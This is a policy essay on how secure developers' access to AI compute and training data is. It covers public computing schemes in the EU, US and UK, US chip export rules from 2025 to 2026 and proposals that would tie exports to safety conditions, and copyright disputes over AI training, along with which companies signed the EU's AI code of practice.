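Researchers and small companies can already get public compute without waiting for the gigafactories. The EU and its partners have invested €2.6 billion in 19 AI Factories across 16 countries, along with 13 smaller "antennas" that give users in other places access and support. Newcomers can apply for up to 5,000 GPU hours through a trial scheme. The Fast Lane offers up to 50,000, and projects that need more can apply for a larger allocation. Waits range from a few working days to about a month.

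At €2 an hour, a full Fast Lane award would cost €100,000 on the market, which could matter a lot to a startup but not to a company training frontier models. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) counts the facilities and their services, but not the people who applied, gave up or needed more time than they received. To test whether short awards discourage developers, researchers would need figures on unsuccessful applicants and users who did not return.

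The US equivalent is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation began a pilot in January 2024 with other federal agencies and technology companies, and announced the first 35 projects that May. The pilot gives researchers and teachers based in the United States access to federal supercomputers, commercial clouds, datasets and AI models. Nvidia pledged $30 million in technology and support, and Microsoft $20 million in cloud computing credits.

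Access to donated resources lasts only as long as companies keep donating them. In 2023, a federal task force recommended that Congress spend $2.6 billion over six years on a full version of NAIRR, but by the end of 2025 Congress had not passed a law to establish it permanently. This weak legal basis made access less certain, but the pilot, whose creation President Joe Biden had ordered, continued after Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

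In 2023 the UK's Conservative government chose Edinburgh as the site of a supercomputer far more powerful than any the country had. In August 2024 the new Labour government withdrew £800 million for the machine and £500 million for expanding the AI Research Resource, a group of public AI supercomputers. It said its predecessor had promised the money without budgeting for it. The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building to house the new machine.

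In June 2025 the same government revived the Edinburgh project with up to £750 million. The university could now use its building, after ten months with no assurance that it would. Meanwhile, the government kept its existing £300 million commitment to the AI Research Resource. The money paid for machines including Isambard-AI in Bristol, which fully opened in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips.

The new government kept funding that was already under contract but dropped funding that ministers had only announced. Gigafactory bidders can likewise expect phase one funding to be more secure than phase two funding. The university would have borne its loss as the machine's host, and no users would have been affected because nobody had yet received time on it. The episode doesn't show that British developers stopped applying for public compute, and they could apply for time on a new machine, Isambard-AI.

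Governance priorities can also affect who gets to use public compute first. The UK government promised its AI Security Institute priority access to the AI Research Resource, which helps the institute test models but means other users may have to wait if it needs the machines. Their access could become less secure even if their awards stay the same.

Access for foreign partners is least settled in the US Genesis Mission. Trump launched this programme by executive order in November 2025, instructing the Department of Energy to connect federal supercomputers, scientific datasets and AI models in a shared platform. The order calls for vetting of outside users, strict cybersecurity and compliance with export controls. Officials must also seek opportunities for international scientific collaboration, but the order does not allocate any computing time to allied governments or companies. An ally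 would need a separate agreement before it could plan on using the platform.

The schemes ask very different things of their participants.

| Scheme and participant | Main duties | Governance regime or subsidy? |
|---|---|---|
| AI gigafactories, builders | EU-controlled leadership, data security, user screening, approval of ownership changes | Public purchasing with substantial governance duties |
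| AI gigafactories, users of public time | Security screening and whatever rules the public buyer sets | Mainly a subsidy if the buyer charges less than the market price |
| EU AI Factories, users | Acknowledgement, publicity events and a final report | Subsidy with light duties |
| NAIRR pilot, users | Eligibility rules and terms of use | Subsidy |
| UK AI Research Resource, users | Terms of use for the approved project | Subsidy |
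| Genesis Mission, outside partners | Vetting, cybersecurity and export controls | Research partnership with security duties |

These duties mostly concern security, ownership and how people use the machines. EU users must also comply with the AI Act, but the same is true on a private cloud. None of these schemes requires developers to accept independent safety tests of their frontier models in return for computing time. A developer might turn down a Fast Lane award because it is too small or too short, but the award would not impose a significant new safety obligation.

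## Chip exports tied to conditions

A government that controls the supply of advanced chips could ask much more of developers than public computing centres do. It can ban unlicensed exports and license sales to buyers who agree to guard their data centres, check their customers or admit inspectors. The United States can do this even for chips made in Taiwan, because its export rules cover foreign-made chips that rely on American technology.

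An exporter can't easily take chips back once they have arrived. Unless the chips contain hardware that limits their use, the exporter has to enforce its conditions mainly by threatening to withhold the next shipment. A buyer unsure of its access therefore has more reason to worry about replacing its chips than about losing the ones it owns.

### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would use control over chip exports to get other states to regulate frontier AI. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not follow safeguards set by an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA. The agency would also check compliance. Developers in a compliant state might have to notify regulators of large training runs, protect their models from theft and submit them to independent tests.

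Only a few governments would need to participate actively, because the essential suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield cites an estimate from his earlier work with colleagues that the controlled chips make up less than 1% of all high-end chips, so the agreement would not affect ordinary computers. Governments would begin with a registry of chips, then add audits of who holds them and security features in the hardware. They would not withhold chips from states outside the agency until the last phase.

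Belfield expects access to advanced chips to be a strong incentive because they are hard to stockpile. New generations arrive so quickly that a company must keep buying to stay at the frontier. If computing capacity loses 40% of its value each year, as in the earlier comparison with fishing quotas, a stockpile keeps 36% of its value after two years and 22% after three. A state could therefore rely on stored chips during a short dispute, but not a long one.

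Belfield describes what importers would have to do in much more detail than what exporters would owe them. A state that returned to compliance could have its case reassessed, but a compliant state would also want to know what happens if an exporter cuts it off for a reason unrelated to compliance. In September 2024, Belfield wrote that American chip controls had enough bipartisan support to continue for the foreseeable future. They have continued, but their terms have changed repeatedly.

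### American terms since January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule. It exempted 18 allies and capped chip exports to about 120 other countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. China, Russia and other adversaries could not buy the chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes new security requirements for storing advanced chips. Small orders of up to roughly 1,700 chips were exempt from the caps.

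Companies could avoid some of the limits by meeting higher security standards. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) outlines how a company based in an allied country could become a "universal validated end user" and deploy up to 7% of its global AI computing power in a single capped country. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* explains that the quotas also covered several years. Although a quota limits what buyers can get, it can also help them plan if they expect the rule to last.

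The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, had given exporters 120 days to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to its summary (BIS, 2025). Two days before that period ended, the Trump administration told officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status".

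The same month, the administration announced plans to sell large numbers of advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. ChinaTalk's *Just Count the Server Racks*, a critical commentary, acknowledged that strong security terms might justify the sales but noted that the terms were not public and might not be final. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to one company in each country, on condition that the companies met security and reporting requirements.

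Both countries had also agreed to invest in the United States. Semafor's *How real are Trump's China deals?* reports that the multitrillion-dollar package Trump announced on his Gulf trip was smaller after excluding old and repackaged deals. If so, the Gulf states may have promised less new investment in return for chips than the announced total implied. But because the promise is vague, the United States could later claim that they have not invested enough.

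In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, an older but still powerful chip, to China in return for 25% of the revenue. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called this "a transformational moment for U.S. technology policy" (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2025). China did not have to regulate frontier AI to qualify. Such sales make an agreement like Belfield's harder to reach, because China gains less by accepting safety obligations if it can get powerful chips without them.

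### The draft with three thresholds

By March 2026 officials were debating a worldwide licensing system. The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, a Reuters report based on a leaked document, describes conditions that rose with the size of the order:

- For fewer than 1,000 chips, a buyer could still need a licence. To qualify for an exemption, the exporter would have to monitor the chips and the buyer would have to use software that stopped them from joining a larger cluster.
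- For up to 100,000 chips, the buyer's government would have to give assurances to the United States.
- For up to 200,000 chips, American export control officials might also visit the site.
- For 200,000 or more, the United States might require foreign governments to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees.

The chips in question were probably the newest ones, since Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* puts the lowest tier at up to 1,000 GB300s. Even the smallest of the EU's planned gigafactories would probably need more than that. France and Germany might therefore have had to give assurances for these gigafactories, although they could have bought chips without limit under the diffusion rule.

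A licence of this kind would have been harder to plan around than a published quota. According to Eastland's *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits* (2026), officials would have reviewed applications case by case, weighing agreements between governments and the amount of computing power each buyer wanted. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March. CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* quotes an official who said it "was always a draft" and cites a former official who thought the administration was divided over how to combine security with AI dominance.

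### The November 2026 rule

The replacement came on 16 November 2026 and took effect three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule formally removed most of the diffusion rule, ending an 18-month period in which companies could not be sure which parts were still valid. The new rule also introduced restrictions in two areas.

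Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are for a company headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the transaction. The Commerce Secretary can add countries, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), so buyers elsewhere can't assume their current terms will continue.

Second, the rule covers remote use. Chinese companies had been renting time on American chips in other countries, which export controls did not clearly forbid. Exporters now need a licence if they know chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. Commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use,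 are exempt.

This second change affects chips that companies have already bought. Suppose a Malaysian operator has 10,000 H100s and rents 4,000 of them to Chinese developers. It has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence for that service. If it doesn't, it can reduce the number it rents to Chinese customers to 750 and find other customers for the remaining 3,250, or carry on and risk "future export restrictions". That threat is serious because the operator will need new chips within a few years, even though nobody is going to remove the old ones.

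Under the rule, chips already installed abroad can also need a new authorisation if the data centre starts using them to serve restricted customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Morrison Foerster says BIS makes "contestable" claims about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal. Some operators who thought they had followed the terms may therefore find that a regulator disagrees.

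This resembles hold-up, because the terms got worse after the operators had built, but the operators had some warning. In May 2025 BIS announced guidance on the consequences of letting Chinese AI models use American chips, and BIS (2026) describes the new rule as a way to stop companies from evading existing restrictions. An operator that built mainly for Chinese developers took a known risk. One with mixed customers, or with affiliates whose ownership is hard to trace, has a better case for being surprised.

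Diplomacy seems to have determined when the rule appeared. Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed for action for months, while Trump's efforts to improve relations with China slowed it. The administration released the rule shortly before the two men left for Asia, and just after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned in a scandal involving suspected Chinese espionage. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* predicts that Congress will add further controls soon. Businesses can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and their comments might lead the administration to tighten or loosen it.

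A company that started planning a data centre in Malaysia in early 2025 could hardly have known what terms would apply when the building was ready, because the United States changed its chip export policy so often before the November rule.

### Security conditions and trade conditions

The conditions attached to American chips since 2025 fall into two groups, and neither includes the frontier AI regulation that Belfield wants importers to adopt.

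| Measure | Security and monitoring | Trade and investment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | National caps, security standards, controls on exporting model weights | Steered construction towards the United States and purchases towards American cloud companies | BIS never enforced it and removed most of it in November 2026 |
| Gulf agreements, May 2025 | Security and reporting requirements, plus Saudi government assurances | Investment in the United States | Commerce authorised large exports in November 2025 |
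| H200 sales to China, December 2025 | National security requirements | A share of the revenue for the US government | Requirements were holding up shipments in March 2026 |
| Draft rule, March 2026 | Monitoring, government assurances, possible site visits | Possible investment in American data centres | Commerce withdrew it |
| New rule, November 2026 | Licences and customer checks | Exemption from the five-country licence requirement for American-headquartered companies | In force since 19 November 2026 |

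The security conditions are mainly meant to keep chips and computing power away from China. They could also contribute to AI safety, because secure data centres make models harder to steal, and knowing where the chips are helps officials notice a secret training run. But a company could meet all of the conditions without testing whether its model was dangerous.

Investment conditions can make a buyer's access less secure. A buyer can keep a licence that depends only on guarding the chips by guarding them well, but if the licence also depends on investment, the buyer may meet every security requirement and still lose access in a trade dispute. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, made a similar criticism of the March draft in the Reuters report. He thought it could reduce smuggling, but worried that its worldwide scope was meant to give the United States bargaining power over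 allies.

### How buyers responded

No published study appears to have measured how buyers changed their plans as American terms changed. The evidence consists of reported orders, government statements and attempts to get around the controls, and much of it comes from people arguing for looser or tighter rules.

The clearest delays were in deliveries. Security requirements held up the H200 shipments to China, and the Gulf buyers waited about six months between the announcement of their deals and the November authorisations. They kept their plans while they waited, although Belfield had expected them to resent limits on their supply. Their patience doesn't show that they trusted the United States, because they had few other places to buy chips of the same quality. The November 2026 rule is too recent to judge whether it has led to cancelled projects. If Malaysian data centres are cancelled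 next year, researchers will have to distinguish investors who feared losing their chips from those who lost their Chinese tenants.

Stockpiling is equally hard to identify. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, which argues for a complete ban on such sales, cites $16 billion in Chinese orders for American chips. If both figures described the same orders, each H200 would cost less than $8,000, far below its usual price, so the figures almost certainly count different things.

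A large order could come from a company that fears a new ban and is buying early, beyond what it can use at once, or from a company with strong demand for AI. Order totals can't distinguish the two, but figures for unused chips in warehouses would. The H200 orders suggest that Belfield's point about stockpiling has limits. Nvidia had already released a better generation, yet many of the largest AI supercomputers still used H200s, according to AI Frontiers. Chips bought just before a ban could therefore stay useful long enough to reduce its effect.

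Other Chinese companies responded by renting capacity abroad, and some allegedly bought smuggled chips. Both take extra effort or money, which is good evidence that the buyers wanted the chips and could not get them directly. But these buyers were still seeking American technology. If their outside option runs on Nvidia chips, the United States keeps much of its leverage, as long as it can cut off that access.

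### Chinese chips and Chinese reluctance

China's domestic chip programme is the most important attempt to do without American supply. Fear of losing access must be part of the explanation, since US export controls have blocked sales of the best American chips to China since October 2022. But China set up a national fund for its semiconductor industry in 2014, for economic and military reasons too. The controls probably made the effort more urgent and gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. How much faster the chipmakers have progressed as a result is unknown.

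Huang and Nvidia argued that selling to China would make it dependent on American chips. GZERO Media rejects this because China is already dependent and is still spending heavily on its own industry. That is a fair objection to the idea that sales alone would stop Chinese investment, but China might have spent even more if the United States had sold it nothing. Comparing Chinese chip investment before and after changes in US export rules would be more informative, though chip factories take years to build and the rules have changed much faster.

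Countries other than China could in principle buy Chinese chips to protect themselves against changes in American policy. There is little sign of a large shift, but this is weak evidence that buyers feel secure, because other factors also limit these purchases. American Compass describes Chinese production as severely constrained and its chips as at least a generation behind, so there may be few to buy. The United States has also discouraged such purchases. In May 2025 BIS announced guidance warning industry about the risks of using Chinese AI chips, including some of Huawei's Ascend models.

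China's reluctance to buy chips it is allowed to buy looks at first like the best evidence that insecure access deters buyers. In April 2025 the United States stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and in July it agreed to let them resume. Within weeks, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, including possible remote shutdown. By December, The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) was claiming that China did not want the chips in the latest deal.

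The reported H200 orders contradict that claim if "China" includes its companies. A company training its next model wants the best chip it can get now, while the government also worries about what happens to the country if supply stops. Beijing may therefore discourage purchases that make sense for individual companies. It may also just want to protect Huawei and other domestic producers from a better competitor.

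A reliable long-term guarantee of American chip supply would help show why Beijing restricts purchases. If Beijing mainly fears losing supply, the guarantee should make it more willing to let companies buy. If it mainly wants to protect its own industry, the guarantee would not change its position, or might make it more restrictive, because a reliable supply of American chips would take more customers from Chinese chipmakers. The United States has never offered such a guarantee, so neither prediction has been properly tested.

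Malaysia's trade minister said shortly before the November rule that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. This may have been an attempt to stay on good terms with the United States, but Malaysia still ended up on the list of countries that need licences. The plan was announced too late for the listing to show that cooperation goes unrewarded. If Malaysia enforces the plan and gets no relief from the licence requirement, other governments will have less reason to copy it.

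### Leverage and the search for alternatives

Suppose American chips are worth 100 a year to a country, and its best alternative, planned in advance, is worth 60. If supply is secure, the country will accept conditions that reduce its benefit from the chips by up to 40 a year, so that is the most the supplier can ask for.

If it sees a one-in-five chance each year that the United States will cut it off even if it complies, the most it will accept falls to 32.5. A cutoff would free it from the conditions but catch it unprepared, leaving it with only 30 from whatever chips it could find. If its doubts also lead it to develop a better alternative, worth 70, the limit falls to 20. Making supply fully secure again would then raise the limit only to 30, because the alternative would still exist.

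The supplier in this example loses more leverage from the buyer's new alternative than from the risk itself. That supports the argument against changing terms too often, but only where buyers can build good alternatives. Most countries can't make advanced chips at any realistic price. They may resent the changes but still accept strict conditions, because the gap between American chips and other chips remains large. China has the best chance of closing that gap, and its agreement also matters most for a worldwide limit on frontier AI.

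*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes using American leverage for this purpose. It argues that China will not agree to a deal on the pace of AI development if that would leave it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to secure a mutual deal. The proposal followed calls from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to slow frontier development.

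Tying chip exports to conditions gives a leading state leverage over its main rival, which it can rarely persuade to slow down just by asking. China wants chips it can't yet fully replace, and the American record since 2022 makes a threat to restrict trade credible. But China must also believe that trade will continue if it agrees, because it gains nothing by accepting limits on its AI developers if it expects new restrictions anyway. Changes to the export terms that make the threat more credible may also make China doubt that trade would continue.

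China can make threats too. GZERO Media reports that Trump backed down in the 2025 trade war after effective Chinese retaliation. The United States has its own reasons to doubt Chinese promises. China bought only 58% of the American goods and services it had agreed to buy in Trump's first-term trade deal, according to a Peterson Institute analysis that Semafor cites. A deal on the pace of AI would need a way for each side to check the other's compliance, or each might cheat because it expected the other to.

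AI Frontiers proposes making chip exports more predictable by matching the quality of the chips the United States sells to China to the performance of those China makes itself. China would know the terms in advance, and the United States would aim to keep a fixed lead in computing power. But chips no better than China's own would be a weak incentive, except where China can't make enough of them. The exported chips would also get better whenever Chinese chipmakers improved, so China would have no reason to slow its domestic programme.

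The talks in November 2026 came close to the situation that Salib and Goldstein describe. The new chip rule took effect on the day of Trump's planned summit with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Bessent was due to discuss safety protocols, testing standards and an emergency channel there with the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. The Los Angeles Times reports that the tighter controls strengthened Bessent's position. But China could not regain the lost computing power by accepting an AI safety agreement, because the rule doesn't offer easier access in return.

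## Training data and unsettled copyright

A chip exporter can enforce its terms by withholding the next shipment. The owner of a book or photograph has less control, because a developer that has already copied the work needs nothing more from the owner. Training usually involves such copying, because the developer puts the works into a dataset, formats them and processes them (Verfassungsblog, 2025). An owner who objects can seldom get the copies back, so the usual remedy is to sue. A developer's main risk with data is therefore having to pay owners years after training, rather than losing supply.

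The two risks can cost a firm about the same on average but expose it to very different losses. The firm in the earlier worked example makes a sunk investment of 20 and then nets 35 a year for five years. With a one-in-five chance each year of losing its compute, the project is worth 54.3. If its compute is safe but there is a one-in-five chance that a court will order it to pay 500 for its training data at the end of the fifth year, the project is worth 50.6. Losing its compute at the start would leave the firm with a loss of only 20, but losing in court would leave it with a loss of 197.8 in present value, which could bankrupt a startup.

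### Four ways to get a right to train

A developer can buy a licence to copy a work for a stated purpose and price. However, the owner may refuse to sell, or the seller may turn out not to hold all the rights. In the second case, the real owner can still sue the developer, which can recover its money from the seller only if the contract allows it and the seller can pay. Some licensing schemes already work. Adobe pays bonuses to contributors to its stock image library when it trains its Firefly models on their pictures, according to DOCMA's *Datenhunger oder Fortschritt*, and the German collecting society VG Bild-Kunst is developing licences that would cover many artists at once.

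A developer that relies on a copyright exception pays nothing and needs nobody's permission. However, it has to judge for itself whether it meets the conditions, and may not find out for years whether a court agrees. If the court disagrees, the developer bears the whole loss.

An access statute obliges data holders, such as hospitals, to supply data to approved users. A developer can't be sure that officials will approve its application, how long they will take, or what it may keep afterwards. If they refuse, it loses what it spent on preparation, and if they later revoke the permit, it may lose the whole project.

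Developers can also use a free, shared dataset of 5.85 billion images paired with text, offered by LAION, a non-profit in Hamburg. The dataset contains links to the images, not the images themselves, as dpa-AFX's *Streit um KI-Datensatz* explains. Each developer therefore has to download its own copies, so a ruling in LAION's favour wouldn't automatically protect developers. They also can't expect a non-profit that gives its data away to compensate them if they are sued.

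### The European exception and its opt-out

The EU's 2019 copyright directive requires member states to permit copying for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis of digital material to find patterns and other information. Anyone, including a company, can use this exception if they have lawful access to the work and the owner has not opted out by reserving the right. Lawful access includes content freely available online, according to Mondaq's *Text And Data Mining For AI Training*. Research organisations have a separate exception that owners can't opt out of. In Germany, a company must also delete its copies after the analysis, so it can't assume it may keep them for its next model (Digital Magazin, *KI-Training Urheberrecht*).

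The directive predates today's chatbots, and lawyers have disagreed about whether training one counts as mining. In November 2026 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, received its first advice on generative AI, in a case the Hungarian publisher Like Company had brought against Google over its Gemini chatbot. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) called the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. Szpunar discussed them anyway, but warned that he would sometimes give "a provisional view only". According to Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026), he thinks the exception generally covers training if the developer meets its conditions, though unusual cases could still fail.

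*Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (Landauro and Foo, 2026) reports that the court follows most such opinions but doesn't have to, and that it will rule in the coming months. If the court takes Szpunar's advice in full, it won't answer the training questions. Developers would then have a favourable opinion from a senior adviser but no binding ruling on them.

Szpunar was stricter about chatbots that look up articles to answer a question. They may infringe publishers' rights if they bypass a paywall or reuse so much of an article's wording that the user no longer needs to read it, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*. This use of data is closer to renting compute, because the chatbot needs ongoing access to new articles, which the publisher can cut off.

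The rules on opting out are also unsettled. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for copying one of his pictures to build its dataset, and a Hamburg appeal court dismissed the claim in December 2025. photoscala's *OLG-Urteil im Fall LAION* (2026) reports that the court accepted the photo agency's reservation of rights as valid but found that it was not machine-readable, and did not decide what an owner would have to do today. The European Publishers Council's *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism’s Expense* (2026) claims that Szpunar's reasoning supports opt-outs written in ordinary language, since modern AI can understand them. The council represents publishers, who would benefit from that reading. If courts adopt it, the same sentence on a website might fail as an opt-out for a copy made in 2021 but succeed for one made in 2026, so a developer using an old dataset would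 need to know the date of each copy.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's appeal in September and will give judgment on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

A developer may also face copyright liability if its model memorises its training data. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over lyrics by nine German songwriters, in a case brought by the collecting society GEMA. The court held that a model that has memorised lyrics contains a copy of them, even if it stores them only as probabilities, and that the mining exception covers temporary analysis but not lasting copies, according to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*. OpenAI is appealing and argues that the court misunderstood how models work, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026).

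In July 2026 GEMA also won in Munich against Suno, an American company whose software generates songs, even though Suno had trained its model in the United States. The court ordered Suno to stop the infringing uses and to disclose its revenue so that GEMA could claim damages. Suno says it will appeal.

Two accounts of the Suno judgment give different reasons why the mining exception failed. Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026) emphasises that Suno copied complete works instead of just extracting data about them. If that were enough to rule out the exception, few developers could rely on it, because training nearly always involves copying complete works. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), published by a journalists' union branch, says that Suno lacked lawful access because it had got around YouTube's download restrictions. A developer could avoid that problem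 by choosing its sources more carefully.

Szpunar's opinion and the Munich rulings don't necessarily conflict. Copying songs to train a model could be lawful even if a model that can reproduce them is not. But a developer can't fully predict what its model will memorise, so it may not know whether it has complied with the law until training is over. It might then have to filter the model's answers, pay for a licence or train again. In November 2025, the English High Court took a different view of whether an image model contains copies of its training pictures, so a developer's legal position may also depend on the country.

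Clearer law would not necessarily help small developers. If courts decided that all training needed a licence, the right to use training data would be more secure, but only companies that could pay would have it. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy dominated by foreign multinationals.

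### Fair use in the United States

American copyright law has no specific exception for data mining, so developers rely on fair use, which allows copying without permission in some circumstances. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. They look especially at whether the use is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that whether AI training is fair use remained unsettled as of 5 November 2026.

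| Case | Position | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic | In June 2025 a judge found that training on books was fair use but did not excuse pirated copies | Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion |
| Kadrey v. Meta | In June 2025 a judge ruled for Meta on training | The ruling covers only 13 authors, and the judge thought such copying would often be illegal |
| Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence | In September 2026 an appeal court found that training a legal search tool was not fair use | The tool did not generate new text |
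| Cases against OpenAI and Microsoft | In September 2026 OpenAI asked a New York court to rule that training is fair use | The court has yet to decide |

The Anthropic settlement gives the best idea of how large these liabilities can be. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. But this settled claims over pirated copies, not training. The judge had treated the two issues separately, as Mondaq's *Out Of The Shadow Library* (2026) explains, and had found that Anthropic could lawfully scan printed books it had bought. Some of the risk therefore came from how Anthropic chose to get its data. The settlement also covers only conduct up to 25 August 2025 and excludes what the company's models produce, so it gives Anthropic no secure right to train in future.

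For a small company, the expense of a long copyright dispute can matter more than who wins it. ROSS had first asked Thomson Reuters for a licence, according to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026). Thomson Reuters declined. It owns Westlaw, a legal research service that ROSS planned to compete with. ROSS then got training material based on Westlaw's case summaries through a third party, and Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. That December ROSS announced that it was closing, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. The appeal court ruled nearly six years later, and a trial on damages is still to come.

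The appeal court also counted the loss of a developing market for licences to train on Westlaw's summaries. Both California judges had refused to count such lost licence fees, partly because any owner could claim to have lost the fee it would have charged, which makes the argument circular. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) suggests that licensing evidence may matter only when a court finds that the use was not transformative. If so, a developer that signs licences could help prove that a market exists, and so weaken its defence for the works it didn't license.

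In September the US Justice Department supported OpenAI and Microsoft against The New York Times, arguing that limits on training could help foreign rivals, according to Curry's *EU Court Adviser Outlines Copyright Risks for Google Gemini*. The courts don't have to agree, but the department's support gives developers some reason to expect a favourable outcome.

### Which developers signed the EU's code

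The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the best available case for testing whether unsettled copyright keeps developers out of a governed regime. Independent experts wrote it to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the law requires all providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that don't comply.

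According to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025), a developer that signs the copyright chapter of the EU code of practice promises to copy only material it can lawfully use, respect opt-outs, reduce the risk of infringing output and handle complaints from copyright owners. In return, the Commission offers less paperwork and more legal certainty about compliance with the AI Act. In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) also expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines for signatories. Signing doesn't give developers any data or stop copyright owners from suing them.

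In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. It separately listed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as having signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list, though a company's absence doesn't prove that it considered signing and refused.

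Some signatories had doubts too. Mistral had recently asked the EU to delay the AI Act by two years, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. OpenAI, by contrast, called the code a workable way to meet EU rules and expand in Europe. Google signed but warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

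### Why Meta and xAI held back

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures that went far beyond the AI Act, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. He didn't specify the uncertainties or mention access to training data. According to TipRanks, he also cited a letter from 44 large European businesses asking the Commission to pause.

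Insecure rights to training data are unlikely to explain Meta's refusal to sign the code. Meta faces the same copyright law whether it signs or not, so refusing doesn't make its rights more secure. The risk is the same under either choice, as in the earlier case of a firm choosing between two facilities that depend on the same imported chips. Copyright risk might persuade a developer to train on less data or to avoid Europe, but it gives the developer little reason to stay out of the code while still selling there.

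Several companies with serious copyright problems also signed, so uncertainty about copyright evidently didn't stop them from taking part. Less than six weeks before the first list of signatories came out, a judge had ordered a trial over Anthropic's pirated books. The New York Times was suing OpenAI, and the Hungarian court had already sent Like Company's case against Google to the Court of Justice. OpenAI was still on the list in September 2026, ten months after it lost to GEMA in Munich. That doesn't show that OpenAI remained confident after the loss, because leaving wouldn't have reduced what it might owe.

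xAI's partial signature is more informative than Meta's refusal, because the same company accepted one part of the code and rejected others. A general distrust of the Commission can't explain that. xAI said it supported AI safety but called the copyright provisions "over-reach", and it described other requirements as harmful to innovation, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI* (2025). This is a complaint about the duties themselves. xAI may have objected to giving up data that the law might allow it to use, for instance if the code would make it respect more opt-outs than a court would. That would be a worry about a known loss of data, not about whether access would last. xAI still has to show that it complies with the AI Act's copyright and transparency rules in some other way, so it didn't avoid those duties by leaving the two chapters unsigned.

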